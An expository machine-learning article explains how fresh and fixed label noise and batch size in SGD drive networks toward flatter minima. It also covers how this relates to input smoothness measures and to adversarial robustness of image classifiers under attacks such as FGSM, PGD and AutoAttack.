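# How label noise and batch size affect the smoothness and adversarial robustness of networks trained by SGD

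## The two kinds of noise, and how smoothness and robustness are measured

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in one variant or another, trains nearly all modern neural networks. It adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each computed from a small random batch of training examples because using all of them every time would take too much computation. This makes the steps noisy, and they get noisier when some of the labels are wrong, whether by accident or because someone changed them on purpose. The noise influences which network training produces. It may affect the network's smoothness, meaning how steeply its output changes as its input changes, and its adversarial robustness, meaning how well it withstands small changes to the input that are designed to mislead it, such as an alteration to a photograph that a person would not notice.

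### The SGD update and batch noise

A classifier network turns an input $x$, say the pixel values of a photograph, into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $f(x)$ for the scores (the logits) and $\theta$ for the weights, which may number in the millions. In supervised training each of $n$ examples $x_i$ comes with a label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how far the network's output on that example lies from its label. The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the average of these. At each step SGD draws a batch of $B$ examples and updates the weights:

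$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step, and $B$ is the batch size. The batch gradient, averaged over all possible draws, equals the gradient over the whole training set. The batch noise is the difference between the two gradients in a single draw.

Larger batches have less gradient noise because they average over more examples. Let $\Sigma_1$ be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, which describes how much they vary across examples in each direction. The sum of $B$ independently drawn gradients has covariance $B\,\Sigma_1$. Dividing the sum by $B$ divides its covariance by $B^2$, which leaves $\Sigma_1/B$. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 16 and the typical size of the noise by a factor of 4.

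Real training code usually draws each batch without replacement from a fixed dataset. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the exact covariance for this case, which has an extra factor of $1 - B/n$. With 50,000 examples and a batch of 512, the factor is 0.99, so its effect is negligible. At $B = n$ it is zero, because the batch is the whole dataset. They also point out that batch size rescales the noise without changing its shape, so the noisiest directions stay the noisiest. Near a minimum, the variance of the weights is proportional to $\eta/B$ for small learning rates, so doubling the batch has much the same effect as halving the learning rate. An experiment that varies only $B$ therefore also varies $\eta/B$.

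Whatever the batch size, batch noise disappears when the network fits every training label exactly and the loss is zero, a state called interpolation. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains why. No $\ell_i$ can be negative, so each one is at its minimum and has zero gradient. Every batch gradient is therefore zero, and SGD stops moving. The cross-entropy loss common in classification only approaches zero, so there the noise fades but never quite stops. Large networks often reach interpolation, so any effect batch noise has on them must mostly occur before that point.

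### Fresh and fixed label noise

Label noise behaves differently, and its effect depends on whether the errors change during training. For example, a network that classifies photographs of cats and dogs might have a single output $f$, with label $y=+1$ for cat and $y=-1$ for dog, and loss $\frac12 (f-y)^2$. The gradient from one photograph of a cat is then $(f-y)\,\nabla_\theta f$.

First consider fresh label noise, in which the label flips with probability 10% before every step. The average label is 0.8, so the network's best output is $f = 0.8$, which still means "cat". The weights do not settle, though, because the error $f - y$ is $-0.2$ nine times in ten and $+1.8$ one time in ten. These errors average to zero, but their standard deviation is 0.6, and they keep moving the weights for as long as training continues. The network cannot memorise the flips, because each one is independent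 of the last.

Fixed label noise is a labeling mistake made before training and never corrected. Suppose someone typed $-1$ for the cat photograph, so that its label is "dog" every time it comes up. A large enough network will eventually output $-1$ for it, at which point the error is zero and the photograph no longer contributes to the weight updates. The learned function then has a dent, because it outputs $-1$ for this photograph and $+1$ for similar ones.

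Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study the fresh kind. Their algorithm adds a perturbation $\varepsilon_i$, equal to $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random, to every label in the batch before each step. The update then splits into a gradient-descent term, a batch-noise term and a label-noise term:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t) - \eta\left[\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_t) - \nabla L(\theta_t)\right] + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \varepsilon_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)$$

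At an interpolating solution, every term on the right-hand side vanishes except $\theta_t$ and the last. Ordinary SGD that starts at such a solution stays there, however poor the solution is. Fresh label noise keeps the weights moving, and Damian and colleagues prove that it favours flat minima. The strength of this effect is $\eta\sigma^2/B$, so a small batch amplifies fresh label noise as well as batch noise.

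Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) study the fixed kind of noise in *How benign is benign overfitting?*. They flip each training label once with some probability, then train the network until it fits all the labels. Memorising the wrong labels makes the network easier to attack. They also found wrong labels already present in two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

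Papers on both kinds of noise use the term "label noise", usually without an adjective, so a reader has to look at the training procedure to know which one is meant. Some cases fall in between. Ziyin and colleagues analyse linear regression with permanent random errors in the labels, but they let the number of examples grow without limit while the number of weights stays fixed, so the model cannot memorise anything. For small learning rates and reasonably large batches, they find that each weight fluctuates with variance $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$. Damian and colleagues derive the same spread for fresh noise, in the directions that affect the output. Fixed noise therefore does its particular damage only when the network has the capacity to fit it.

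### Flat and sharp minima

At a minimum $\theta^*$ no small change to the weights lowers the training loss. Around it the loss rises like the sides of a bowl, and the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the weights, describes the bowl:

$$L(\theta^* + v) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac12 v^\top H v$$

Most papers summarize $H$ by one of two numbers. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction, where a step of length $r$ raises the loss by $\frac12 r^2 \lambda_{\max}$. The trace, $\operatorname{tr} H$, is the sum of the curvature over all directions. Adding independent zero-mean noise of variance $s^2$ to every weight raises the loss by $\frac12 s^2 \operatorname{tr} H$ on average. A minimum is flat when the chosen number is low and sharp when it is high. The choice can matter a good deal, because a minimum with one eigenvalue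 of 100 and ninety-nine of 0 has the same trace as one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1, but its largest eigenvalue is a hundred times greater.

Both numbers depend on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Consider a toy network $f(x) = abx$ with two weights, trained with squared loss on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The weights $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ both fit the example perfectly and compute the same function, $f(x) = x$. But the trace of the Hessian at these solutions is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. A flat minimum and a sharp one can therefore give networks with the same output on every input, including adversarial ones. Any argument that flatness implies smoothness has to rule out such cases.

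### Measures of smoothness

Smoothness concerns derivatives with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. For a network with $K$ scores and $d$ input numbers, the derivative at $x$ is a $K \times d$ matrix, the Jacobian $\nabla_x f(x)$. With a single score, it is a vector, the input gradient. Two norms measure the Jacobian's size. The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the network stretches any small change to $x$. The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it reflects every direction, not only the one stretched most.

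Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use the second to define geometric complexity:

$$\mathrm{GC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_F^2$$

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, use the first to define the empirical Lipschitz constant:

$$C_{\text{emp}} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2^2\right)^{1/2}$$

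For a ten-class problem, geometric complexity always lies between $C_{\text{emp}}^2$ and $10\,C_{\text{emp}}^2$. With a single output, each measure can be computed from the other.

They also share two weaknesses. First, both are averages, so a few very steep places barely affect them. If 999 training points have a Jacobian norm of 1 and one point has a norm of 30, the root mean square is about 1.4. This is a problem for studying fixed label noise, where the steep places may well be the few regions around wrongly labeled points. Second, both depend only on the data points. As Dherin and colleagues note, a function that is nearly level at every training example but very steep in between has low geometric complexity and a high Lipschitz constant.

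The true Lipschitz constant $C$ has neither weakness. It is the smallest number for which $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le C\,\|x - x'\|$ holds for every pair of inputs, and for a differentiable network it equals the largest Jacobian norm anywhere:

$$C = \sup_x \|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2$$

The Lipschitz constant also covers inputs that resemble no real image, so one steep spot among them can determine its value. It is also NP-hard to compute, so researchers work with bounds. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) use the largest Jacobian norm among the training points as a lower bound and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as an upper bound. For ResNet50, a fifty-layer image classifier, the two bounds differ by about 40 orders of magnitude.

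The lower bound seems to be a much better guide than the upper bound. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Khromov and Singh sampled a million points across the whole input region. The steepest had a norm of 144.2, compared with a lower bound of 135.8 and an upper bound of 389.1. For a larger network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they blended the thousand steepest training images to look for steeper points between them, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. That is decent evidence that the maximum over training points is not wildly wrong, though blends cover only a small part of the space between training images.

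### Adversarial error and the attacks that estimate it

The natural error of a classifier is the share of test examples it gets wrong. Adversarial error adds an opponent. Write $\hat y(z)$ for the class that the network predicts at $z$. The adversarial error at radius $\epsilon$, in the definition of Sanyal and colleagues, is

$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\left[\text{there exists } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } \hat y(z) \neq y\right]$$

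Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the natural error. The usual distance is the maximum norm, under which the opponent may change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$. A common value of $\epsilon$ on CIFAR-10 is 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Many papers report adversarial (or "robust") accuracy, which is one minus the adversarial error.

Adversarial robustness is different from "robustness to label noise", a phrase that appears in the same papers. A training method is robust to label noise if test accuracy stays high even when some training labels are wrong. This is measured by natural error, the error on test inputs that no adversary has altered. Sanyal and colleagues describe networks that fit wrong labels and keep good test accuracy but are still easy to fool with adversarial inputs.

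Adversarial error is hard to measure because it depends on whether a suitable $z$ exists, and nobody can try every $z$, so researchers run attacks instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one step. It moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, giving $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back into the allowed range whenever it leaves.

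An attack can miss a fooling input that exists, so measured adversarial error is a lower bound on the true error, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on perturbed images against attacks of increasing strength. The same network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

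The error can be far larger when a network's gradients are uninformative. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) discusses this problem, known as gradient masking. The gradients are missing, tiny or noisy, so an attack that follows them fails even though inputs that fool the network exist nearby. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack partly to catch such cases. It combines four attacks that need no tuning, one of which uses no gradients. Their paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), re-tested more than fifty published defences and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Even iterated gradient attacks can fail badly. On one defence, AutoAttack's PGD-style attack on the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy 89 percentage points higher than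 the best attack did.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, an established adversarial training method, produced gradient masking at particular settings of batch size, learning rate and one other parameter. A researcher who compares batch sizes using FGSM alone could therefore mistake a change in masking for a change in robustness.

### Margin against gradient

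It is tempting to treat a small input gradient as the same thing as robustness, and a linear classifier is enough to show why it isn't. Let the score be $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with the predicted class given by its sign. The input gradient is $w$ everywhere. A perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can shift the score by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and one that changes each coordinate by at most $\epsilon$ can shift it by at most $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. To change the prediction, the shift has to use up the margin, $|f(x)|$. The smallest perturbation that works therefore has size

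$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{gradient norm}} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|}$$

with whichever norm fits the opponent. Here are three classifiers at the same input, $x = (2, 1)$:

| Classifier | $w$ | $b$ | Margin | Gradient norm $\|w\|_2$ | Smallest Euclidean perturbation that flips it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| B | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

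B is A with every score divided by ten. This makes its gradient ten times smaller and its geometric complexity a hundred times smaller, but B is exactly as easy to fool as A. C has the same small gradient as B, but its decision boundary is much closer to $x$, so it can be fooled by a perturbation a tenth the size of the one needed to fool B.

The denominator grows quickly with the number of input coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If the average absolute weight is only 0.01, changing each coordinate by 8/255 can move a linear score by nearly 1. Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rose to 99%. FGSM finds the worst perturbation for a linear model, so 99% is the true adversarial error on those test images rather than a lower bound.

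For a deep network, the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The ratio of the margin to its gradient norm is only a local estimate of robustness, because the gradient changes as the input moves. A guarantee requires a Lipschitz constant. If the margin at $x$ is $m$ and the margin has Lipschitz constant $C_m$, no perturbation smaller than $m/C_m$ can change the prediction.

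The scale of the scores can also make smoothness measurements misleading in ordinary training. In the cat example, flipping a new 10% of the labels at each step lowered the target from 1 to 0.8. If this flipping applies to every photograph and only shrinks all outputs by a fifth, input gradients and margins also shrink by a fifth. Geometric complexity then falls by 36%, but the network is exactly as easy to attack as before.

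## Theory: why fresh label noise leads SGD to flat minima

### A model with two weights

Fresh label noise can move SGD to a flatter minimum even when the weights already fit every training example. The toy network from the previous section, $f(x) = abx$ with the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$, shows how. Its minima form the curve $ab = 1$. On this curve, the Hessian trace $a^2 + b^2$ is lowest at $a = b = 1$, where it equals 2.

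Suppose that at each step SGD sees the label $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The residual is $r = ab - 1 - \varepsilon$, and the new weights are

$$a' = a - \eta b r, \qquad b' = b - \eta a r$$

Squaring both and subtracting cancels the terms in $2\eta abr$ and leaves

$$a'^2 - b'^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)(a^2 - b^2)$$

Hofmann (2026) derives this identity in *The Map Behind the Flow*, a study of gradient descent on exactly solvable models. It holds exactly at every step. On the curve of minima, the trace equals $\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2 + 4}$, so shrinking the imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ means moving to a flatter minimum.

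With $\eta = 0.1$ and starting weights $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, the imbalance is 3.75 and the trace is 4.25. Without label noise, the residual is zero, so the weights never move. If the starting weights do not fit the example, noiseless training shrinks $r$ to zero, the factor $1 - \eta^2 r^2$ goes to 1, and the imbalance stops changing.

With label noise, $r^2$ averages about $\sigma^2$ however good the fit is. For $\sigma = 1$ and $B = 1$, the imbalance therefore shrinks by about $\eta^2\sigma^2$, or 1%, per step. At exactly 1%, the imbalance would be 1.4 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 500, and the trace would fall from 4.25 to 2.4 after 100 steps and 2.00 after 500. If each step instead averages ten copies of the example with independently perturbed labels, the noise variance is a tenth as large, so the imbalance shrinks by 0.1% per step and takes ten times as long to fall by the same amount.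 Throughout, the product $ab$ fluctuates around a value close to 1, so the function $x \mapsto abx$ stays nearly the same on average while the minimum gets flatter.

The 1% figure is only the leading term, because the fluctuations of $ab$ add to $r^2$. Near $a = b$, Hofmann's rate for small noise is $\eta^2\sigma^2/(1-\eta)$, which would make it 1.1%. This formula breaks down as $\eta$ approaches 1, where gradient descent becomes unstable even at the flattest minimum. At $\eta = 1$, Hofmann predicts a rate of about $0.68\sigma$, proportional to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 0.01$ that is 0.7% per step, compared with about 0.0001% at $\eta = 0.1$, and simulations agreed with the prediction to within about 1%.

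### From jitter to drift

A large network has many more weights than training examples, so its interpolating solutions also form a continuous set, usually a very high-dimensional surface. The general argument for how SGD moves along this surface has three parts: the noise makes the weights jitter around the surface, the jitter occurs only in curved directions, and its average effect is a slow drift along the surface towards lower curvature.

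At an interpolating solution with squared loss, the Hessian has a simple form, $H = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla f_i \nabla f_i^\top$, where $\nabla f_i$ is the gradient of the network's output on example $i$ with respect to the weights. The kick from label noise at each step is a sum of the same gradients with random signs, multiplied by $\eta\sigma/B$. Its covariance is therefore proportional to the Hessian:

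$$\text{covariance of the kick} = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}\,H = \eta\lambda H, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

The kicks have variance $\eta\lambda h$ in a direction with curvature $h$, so to this order there are none in the flat directions along the surface.

The loss gradient pulls the weights back. In a direction of curvature $h$, it multiplies any displacement by $1 - \eta h$ at each step. The jitter settles when the variance $v$ that the pull removes equals the variance that the kicks add, so $v = (1-\eta h)^2 v + \eta\lambda h$. The solution, as Damian and colleagues also find, is

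$$v = \frac{\lambda}{2 - \eta h}$$

For a small learning rate, the jitter is about the same in every curved direction, with $v$ close to $\lambda/2$, because a sharper direction has larger kicks but also a proportionally stronger pull. At larger learning rates, steps in sharp directions overshoot and $v$ grows there.

The drift comes from the third derivative of the loss, which describes how curvature changes from place to place. Write $\xi$ for the displacement due to jitter. The loss gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

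$$\nabla L(\theta^* + \xi) \approx H\xi + \tfrac12 \nabla^3 L(\xi, \xi)$$

The term $H\xi$ averages to zero because the jitter $\xi$ is symmetric around zero. The other term is quadratic in $\xi$, so opposite displacements do not cancel. The jitter has variance $\lambda/2$ in every curved direction, so this term averages to $\frac{\lambda}{4}\nabla \operatorname{tr} H$.

SGD with fresh label noise can be compared to a ball bouncing in a valley with a level floor and walls that close in towards one end. If the ball bounces the same distance from side to side everywhere, it climbs higher up the walls at the narrow end, so its average height is lower at the wide end. The average slope therefore pushes it towards the wide end. The walls stop any drift across the valley, but nothing opposes drift along the floor, so these tiny pushes add up.

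On average, each step moves the weights along the floor by $-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{4B}\nabla \operatorname{tr} H$, reducing $\operatorname{tr} H$. In the toy model, $\nabla(a^2+b^2) = (2a, 2b)$, so this drift shrinks the imbalance by a fraction $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ per step, the same 1% as before. The jitter settles in roughly $1/\eta$ steps and the drift takes roughly $1/\eta^2$, so for a small learning rate most of the flattening happens long after the network has fitted the data.

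### Why batch noise stops and label noise continues

Batch noise has a similar structure, but with each example's residual $r_i$ in place of the random perturbation $\varepsilon_i$. The residuals are all zero at an interpolating solution, so batch noise vanishes there, but fresh label noise does not.

*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) shows that, in the limit of small steps, label noise and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) both move the weights along the zero-loss set, though on different time scales. Ordinary batch noise doesn't move them on either time scale. This result covers only training after the network has fitted the data, so batch noise could still matter earlier.

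Before that point, the drift argument applies to batch noise only loosely. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes batch noise as strongest in directions of high curvature in many large networks, which is the property the argument needs. But the match is approximate, and the noise may also have heavy tails, meaning very large kicks are more common than in a normal distribution. Damian and colleagues also found that, for a general noise covariance, the quantity the drift lowers can change as the weights move. They construct an example in which SGD with batch noise cycles for ever instead of settling.

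Label noise persists as long as the network cannot memorise it, even if the labels are never redrawn. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, point out that a dataset with two copies of each example, one labeled $y + \sigma$ and the other $y - \sigma$, gives the same training dynamics as redrawing the labels. No function can fit both labels, so the residuals cannot go to zero. A large network can memorise ordinary wrong labels, because each input has only one label.

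### From a local result to a global one

Blanc and colleagues were the first to prove that the drift exists. Their theorem covers networks of any width and depth, provided the activation functions are smooth, the loss is squared error and the label noise is bounded. The quantity that SGD lowers is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$$

the mean squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights. At an interpolating solution this is the Hessian trace.

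The theorem describes how SGD behaves near one such solution. If a small move along the zero-error surface would lower this quantity to first order, then after $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps SGD has moved a distance of at least order $\eta^{0.4}$. Otherwise, it stays closer than that for at least as many steps. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$, the distance is of order 0.025 and the number of steps is about 2.5 million. The distance goes to zero with the learning rate, so the theorem by itself does not show that SGD ever reaches a substantially flatter minimum.

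In the toy model the drift changes the weights and leaves the function alone, but in larger models the function usually changes too. Blanc and colleagues studied two-layer networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, on one-dimensional data. Suppose that such a network fits the data but switches between curving upwards and curving downwards more often than the data require. They prove that a tiny change to the weights then keeps the fit and lowers the regulariser. (ReLU has a kink, so their main theorem does not strictly apply here.)

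In one experiment, SGD fitted the points with a curve of length 5.2 without label noise and about 4.3 with it. With label noise, the curve shortened slowly, after the training error was already near zero. The inputs were one-dimensional, which is an easy case, and whether flatter minima generally give smoother functions needs a separate argument.

Damian and colleagues extended the local result to a global one. They show that SGD with fresh label noise behaves like gradient descent on a regularised loss, $L + \lambda R$, with

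$$\lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}, \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\operatorname{tr}\log\left(I - \frac{\eta}{2}\nabla^2 L(\theta)\right)$$

The matrix logarithm acts on each eigenvalue $h_i$ of the Hessian separately, so $R$ is a sum over eigenvalues:

$$R = \sum_i -\frac{1}{2\eta}\log\left(1 - \frac{\eta h_i}{2}\right) = \sum_i \left(\frac{h_i}{4} + \frac{\eta h_i^2}{16} + \frac{\eta^2 h_i^3}{48} + \dots\right)$$

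As $\eta$ goes to zero only the first term survives, and $R$ becomes a quarter of the Hessian trace, as in the drift argument. At larger learning rates the other terms penalise large eigenvalues more heavily. For $\eta = 0.1$ the values are:

| Eigenvalue $h$ | $h/4$ | Contribution to $R$ | Increase in $R$ per unit of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 4.75 | 15.0 | 5 |

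The contribution becomes infinite at $h = 2/\eta = 20$. So label noise lowers the sum of the curvatures when the learning rate is small, but mainly lowers the largest curvature when the learning rate is large.

The regularised loss also explains why the noise slightly shrinks the average function in the toy model. For small $\eta$ the loss is $\frac12(ab-1)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{4}(a^2+b^2)$, and its minimum is at $a = b$ with $ab = 1 - \lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the average function therefore shrinks from $x$ to about $0.95x$. This happens because the noise never stops. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the shrinkage but also slows the drift.

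### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

The theorem of Damian and colleagues needs several conditions:

- The network's output on each example, along with its first and second derivatives, must change at a bounded rate as the weights change. This rules out the kinks of ReLU, and even $f(x) = abx$ satisfies it only within a bounded region.
- The learning rate must stay below $2/\ell$ by a fixed margin, where $\ell$ is an upper bound on the curvature at any global minimum.
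- Wherever the loss is close to zero, its gradient must not be too small for the remaining loss. Formally, $L \le \mu\|\nabla L\|^{1+\delta}$ for some $\mu > 0$ and $0 < \delta \le \frac12$. Any analytic loss meets this condition on a closed and bounded region.
- Training must start near a solution with almost zero loss.

Under these conditions, SGD with a small enough $\lambda$ will, with high probability, come within a distance $\gamma$ of a point where the gradient of $L/\lambda + R$ has norm at most $\epsilon$. Without the division by $\lambda$, every minimum of the training loss would meet this condition, however sharp, because the gradient of $\lambda R$ is tiny when $\lambda$ is tiny.

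The theorem guarantees only that SGD reaches a point with a small gradient, which need not be the flattest minimum, or even a local minimum of $R$. For $\delta = \frac12$, the bound on the number of steps grows as $\epsilon^{-6} + \gamma^{-3}$, so halving $\epsilon$ can multiply it by 64. The bound also includes factors that are polynomial in the numbers of weights and examples. The theorem is probably best read as identifying the direction of the drift and what controls its strength. In CIFAR-10 runs, Damian and colleagues saw the trace fall when training started from poor interpolating solutions.

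The proof splits the weights into a path of gradient descent on the regularised loss, mean-zero random jitter, and a small error. This split holds only for a limited time, so the proof repeatedly restarts it from a new reference point. Between restarts, the regularised loss falls by at least a fixed amount, until SGD gets near a stationary point.

They also analyze momentum, a common variant of SGD that adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to the current one. Momentum multiplies $\lambda$ by $1/(1-\beta)$, a factor of 10 at the usual $\beta = 0.9$. It also replaces $\eta$ with $\eta/(1+\beta)$ inside $R$, which weakens the extra penalty on large eigenvalues. They prove only the local part of the argument for momentum, without the restarts.

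The full theorem extends to two-class classification, where each label flips with probability $p$ at every step. With squared loss and $p = 0.1$, the noise variance is $4p(1-p) = 0.36$, as in the cat example of the previous section. With the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, it is $p(1-p) = 0.09$. Flipping also gives the logistic loss a minimum that the network can reach. With clean labels, this loss keeps falling as the scores grow, but with 10% flips the average loss is lowest at a score of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ and rises for larger scores.

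Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, describe the whole path along the surface of minima, in the limit as $\eta$ goes to zero. They measure time as $t = \eta^2 \times$ the number of steps, which speeds up the slow drift enough to remain visible in the limit. With squared loss and one example per step, SGD then follows

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,P(Y)\,\nabla\operatorname{tr}\nabla^2 L(Y)$$

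where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the surface. The limiting path is not random at all, even though it arises from random kicks. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface with a constant number of curved directions.

The framework also handles other kinds of noise. Noise of equal strength in every direction produces a random walk along the surface and a drift that lowers the sum of the logarithms of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues. Only noise with a covariance proportional to the Hessian produces the simple flow that lowers the Hessian's trace.

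### Sparse regression, where flatness picks out the right answer

None of these results shows that the flatter solution is better. The clearest case where it is provably better is a modified linear model, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j^2 x_j$, with $d$ weights $v_j$, coefficients $\beta_j = v_j^2$, and fewer than $d$ examples. The data are generated by a sparse coefficient vector with only $k$ nonzero entries. Many other coefficient vectors also fit the data, and nearly all of them predict badly on new inputs.

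The Hessian trace of this model is proportional to $\sum_j \beta_j$, with each coefficient weighted by the mean square of its input. Flat solutions are therefore those with a small sum of coefficients. The Lasso, a long-established statistical method, minimises the same sum because doing so tends to set unneeded coefficients exactly to zero.

HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Shape Matters* that label noise achieves this without an explicit penalty. The noise multiplies each $v_j$ by a random factor $1 + \eta\varepsilon x_j$. The factor averages 1, but its logarithm averages slightly less than 0, so repeated multiplication shrinks each weight unless fitting the data counteracts this. With about $k^2$ examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, SGD with label noise recovers the truth from arbitrarily large starting weights. Without noise, gradient descent from large starting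 weights converges to a solution near its starting point that fits the training data but can be far from the truth.

They also show that the form of the noise matters, because normally distributed noise of equal strength on every weight does not shrink unneeded weights. With $n \le d/3$ examples, the weights do not settle into a stable distribution, even when the true coefficients are all zero. In their simulation, the weights diverged.

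HaoChen and colleagues saw a similar contrast in VGG19, an image classifier, on the hundred-class dataset CIFAR-100. Adding normally distributed noise to large-batch training improved validation error by around 2%, while adding label noise improved it by around 15%, matching small-batch training. The experiment tested accuracy on clean images, so it isn't direct evidence about smoothness or robustness.

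The theorem requires label noise at least on the order of $d^2$ times the square of the starting weights, which for large $d$ is far greater than the labels, and a learning rate schedule with three stages. Li and colleagues removed both conditions for a version of the model that also allows negative coefficients. Their result requires on the order of $k \ln d$ examples, which is the best possible rate, and a constant but sufficiently small learning rate. Without label noise, gradient descent from very large starting weights has an expected error of at least $1 - n/d$ times the squared norm of the true coefficients. With a tenth as many examples as coefficients, the expected error is at least 90% of that squared norm.

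The result of Li and colleagues holds in the limit of a vanishing learning rate. Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, criticise the earlier general results as local or asymptotic and derive explicit bounds at finite times. They replace the discrete steps by a continuous random process and show that the process is tied to the problem

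$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \|X\beta - y\|^2 + s\sum_j h_j \beta_j$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $h_j$ is the mean square of input coordinate $j$, both rescaled by the number of examples. The strength $s$ is the learning rate times the label noise variance, divided by $n$.

For typical random inputs, if $s$ is less than about twice the smallest nonzero coefficient, the unneeded coefficients go to zero exponentially fast and the others fluctuate around their true values at a scale of $\sqrt{s}$. If $s$ is more than about twice the largest coefficient, every coefficient goes to zero and the model learns nothing. The theorems do not cover the range in between. In a simulation with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, 4 of them nonzero, both gradient descent and SGD recovered the true coefficients only with label noise.

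### Starting from random weights

Most of the general theorems assume that SGD starts near a solution that already fits the data. Two recent papers analyze training with label noise from a random initialization, but for much simpler networks.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies wide two-layer networks with no activation function. Without label noise, such a network tends to stay in the lazy regime, where each weight hardly moves from its starting value and the network learns few features. Label noise shrinks the first-layer weights until the network leaves this regime, after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$. The mechanism is the toy identity in higher dimensions. In each hidden unit, the squared size of the first-layer weights minus the square of the second-layer weight changes by a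 term in $\eta^2 r^2$. Because the second-layer weights start small, the shrinking occurs in the first layer. The analysis requires a very small learning rate and a large dataset.

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) study memorisation directly in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. Each input in their artificial dataset combines a signal, which reveals the class and is the same, up to sign, for every example, with random noise unique to that example. A network can reach zero training error by memorising this input noise, and gradient descent does so when the signal is weak. They prove that the training loss then becomes as small as desired while the test error stays above 24%.

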